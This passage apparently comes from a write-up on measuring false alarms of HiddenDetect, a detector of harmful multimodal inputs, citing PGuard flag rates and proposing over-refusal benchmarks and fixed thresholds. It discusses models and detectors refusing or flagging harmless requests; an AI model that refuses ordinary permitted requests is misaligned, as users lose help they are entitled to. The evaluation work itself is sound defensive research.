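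The benchmark probably overstates false alarms in ordinary use. A quarter of its harmless inputs come from XSTest, whose questions are meant to sound dangerous in ways that few users' questions do. *PGuard* (2026), a trained detector for multimodal models, raised fewer false alarms on real traffic than on questions of this kind. Depending on the version, it flagged an average of about 6% to 15% of the harmless queries in XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of safe questions that sound toxic. On real, harmless traffic, it flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of text queries and only 0.11% to 0.60% of queries with images.

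HiddenDetect may show a similar drop, but it may not be as large, because PGuard is a different kind of detector. An operator could test this by running HiddenDetect on a sample of ordinary requests, and the result would help them decide how to handle flagged requests. If most flags are wrong, blocking every flagged request would frustrate many users, while sending it to a slower, more accurate check would only delay them. At the benchmark's rates on LLaVA, the second check would handle about 17% of all requests, and it couldn't catch attacks that HiddenDetect missed.

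### Harmless images that would make a better test

A proper test needs harmless images that share the alarming features of harmful ones. Several benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse safe requests, already contain such images. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues used these benchmarks.

*MOSSBench* (2024) is an early collection of safe queries that multimodal models tend to refuse, including some where the image exaggerates the risk. It also divides a model's response into perceiving the image, working out the user's intent and judging safety. If HiddenDetect flags a harmless picture of a knife, this division could help a developer tell whether the model misread the picture or misjudged the request.

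*VSCBench* (2025) would probably be the best general test for false alarms. It has 3,600 image-text pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety, some mainly in the image and others mainly in the text. The similarity makes it harder for a detector to score well by recognising a dataset's style.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs every image with the same request to describe it. Each image contains a written instruction, such as how to make a bomb or how to make a cake, so neither the prompt nor the presence of text can explain a difference in scores. The harmless instructions don't sound dangerous, so the set can't test harmless text that does, such as warning signs or crime headlines. Describing an image that contains bomb-making instructions may also be acceptable, and an operator has to decide whether flagging it would then be a false alarm.

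*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* pairs safe questions with harmful images, and these pairs are the most useful material for testing for false alarms on pictures of weapons and wounds. A developer could run HiddenDetect on the same safe question with a harmful image, an ordinary image, a blank image and no image. Rendered text could be a fifth condition. The differences in score would show how much each kind of image contributes.

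MoHoBench would test for false alarms when a model apologizes for being unable to answer a question. VizWiz already contains harmless photographs with such questions, and publishing HiddenDetect's false-positive rate on those 450 inputs would require no new data.

These tests should use a threshold set beforehand on ordinary photographs, as an operator would. If a developer resets the threshold for each benchmark, a group of harmless images that all score high could appear to cause few false alarms, even though the deployed detector would flag nearly all of them.
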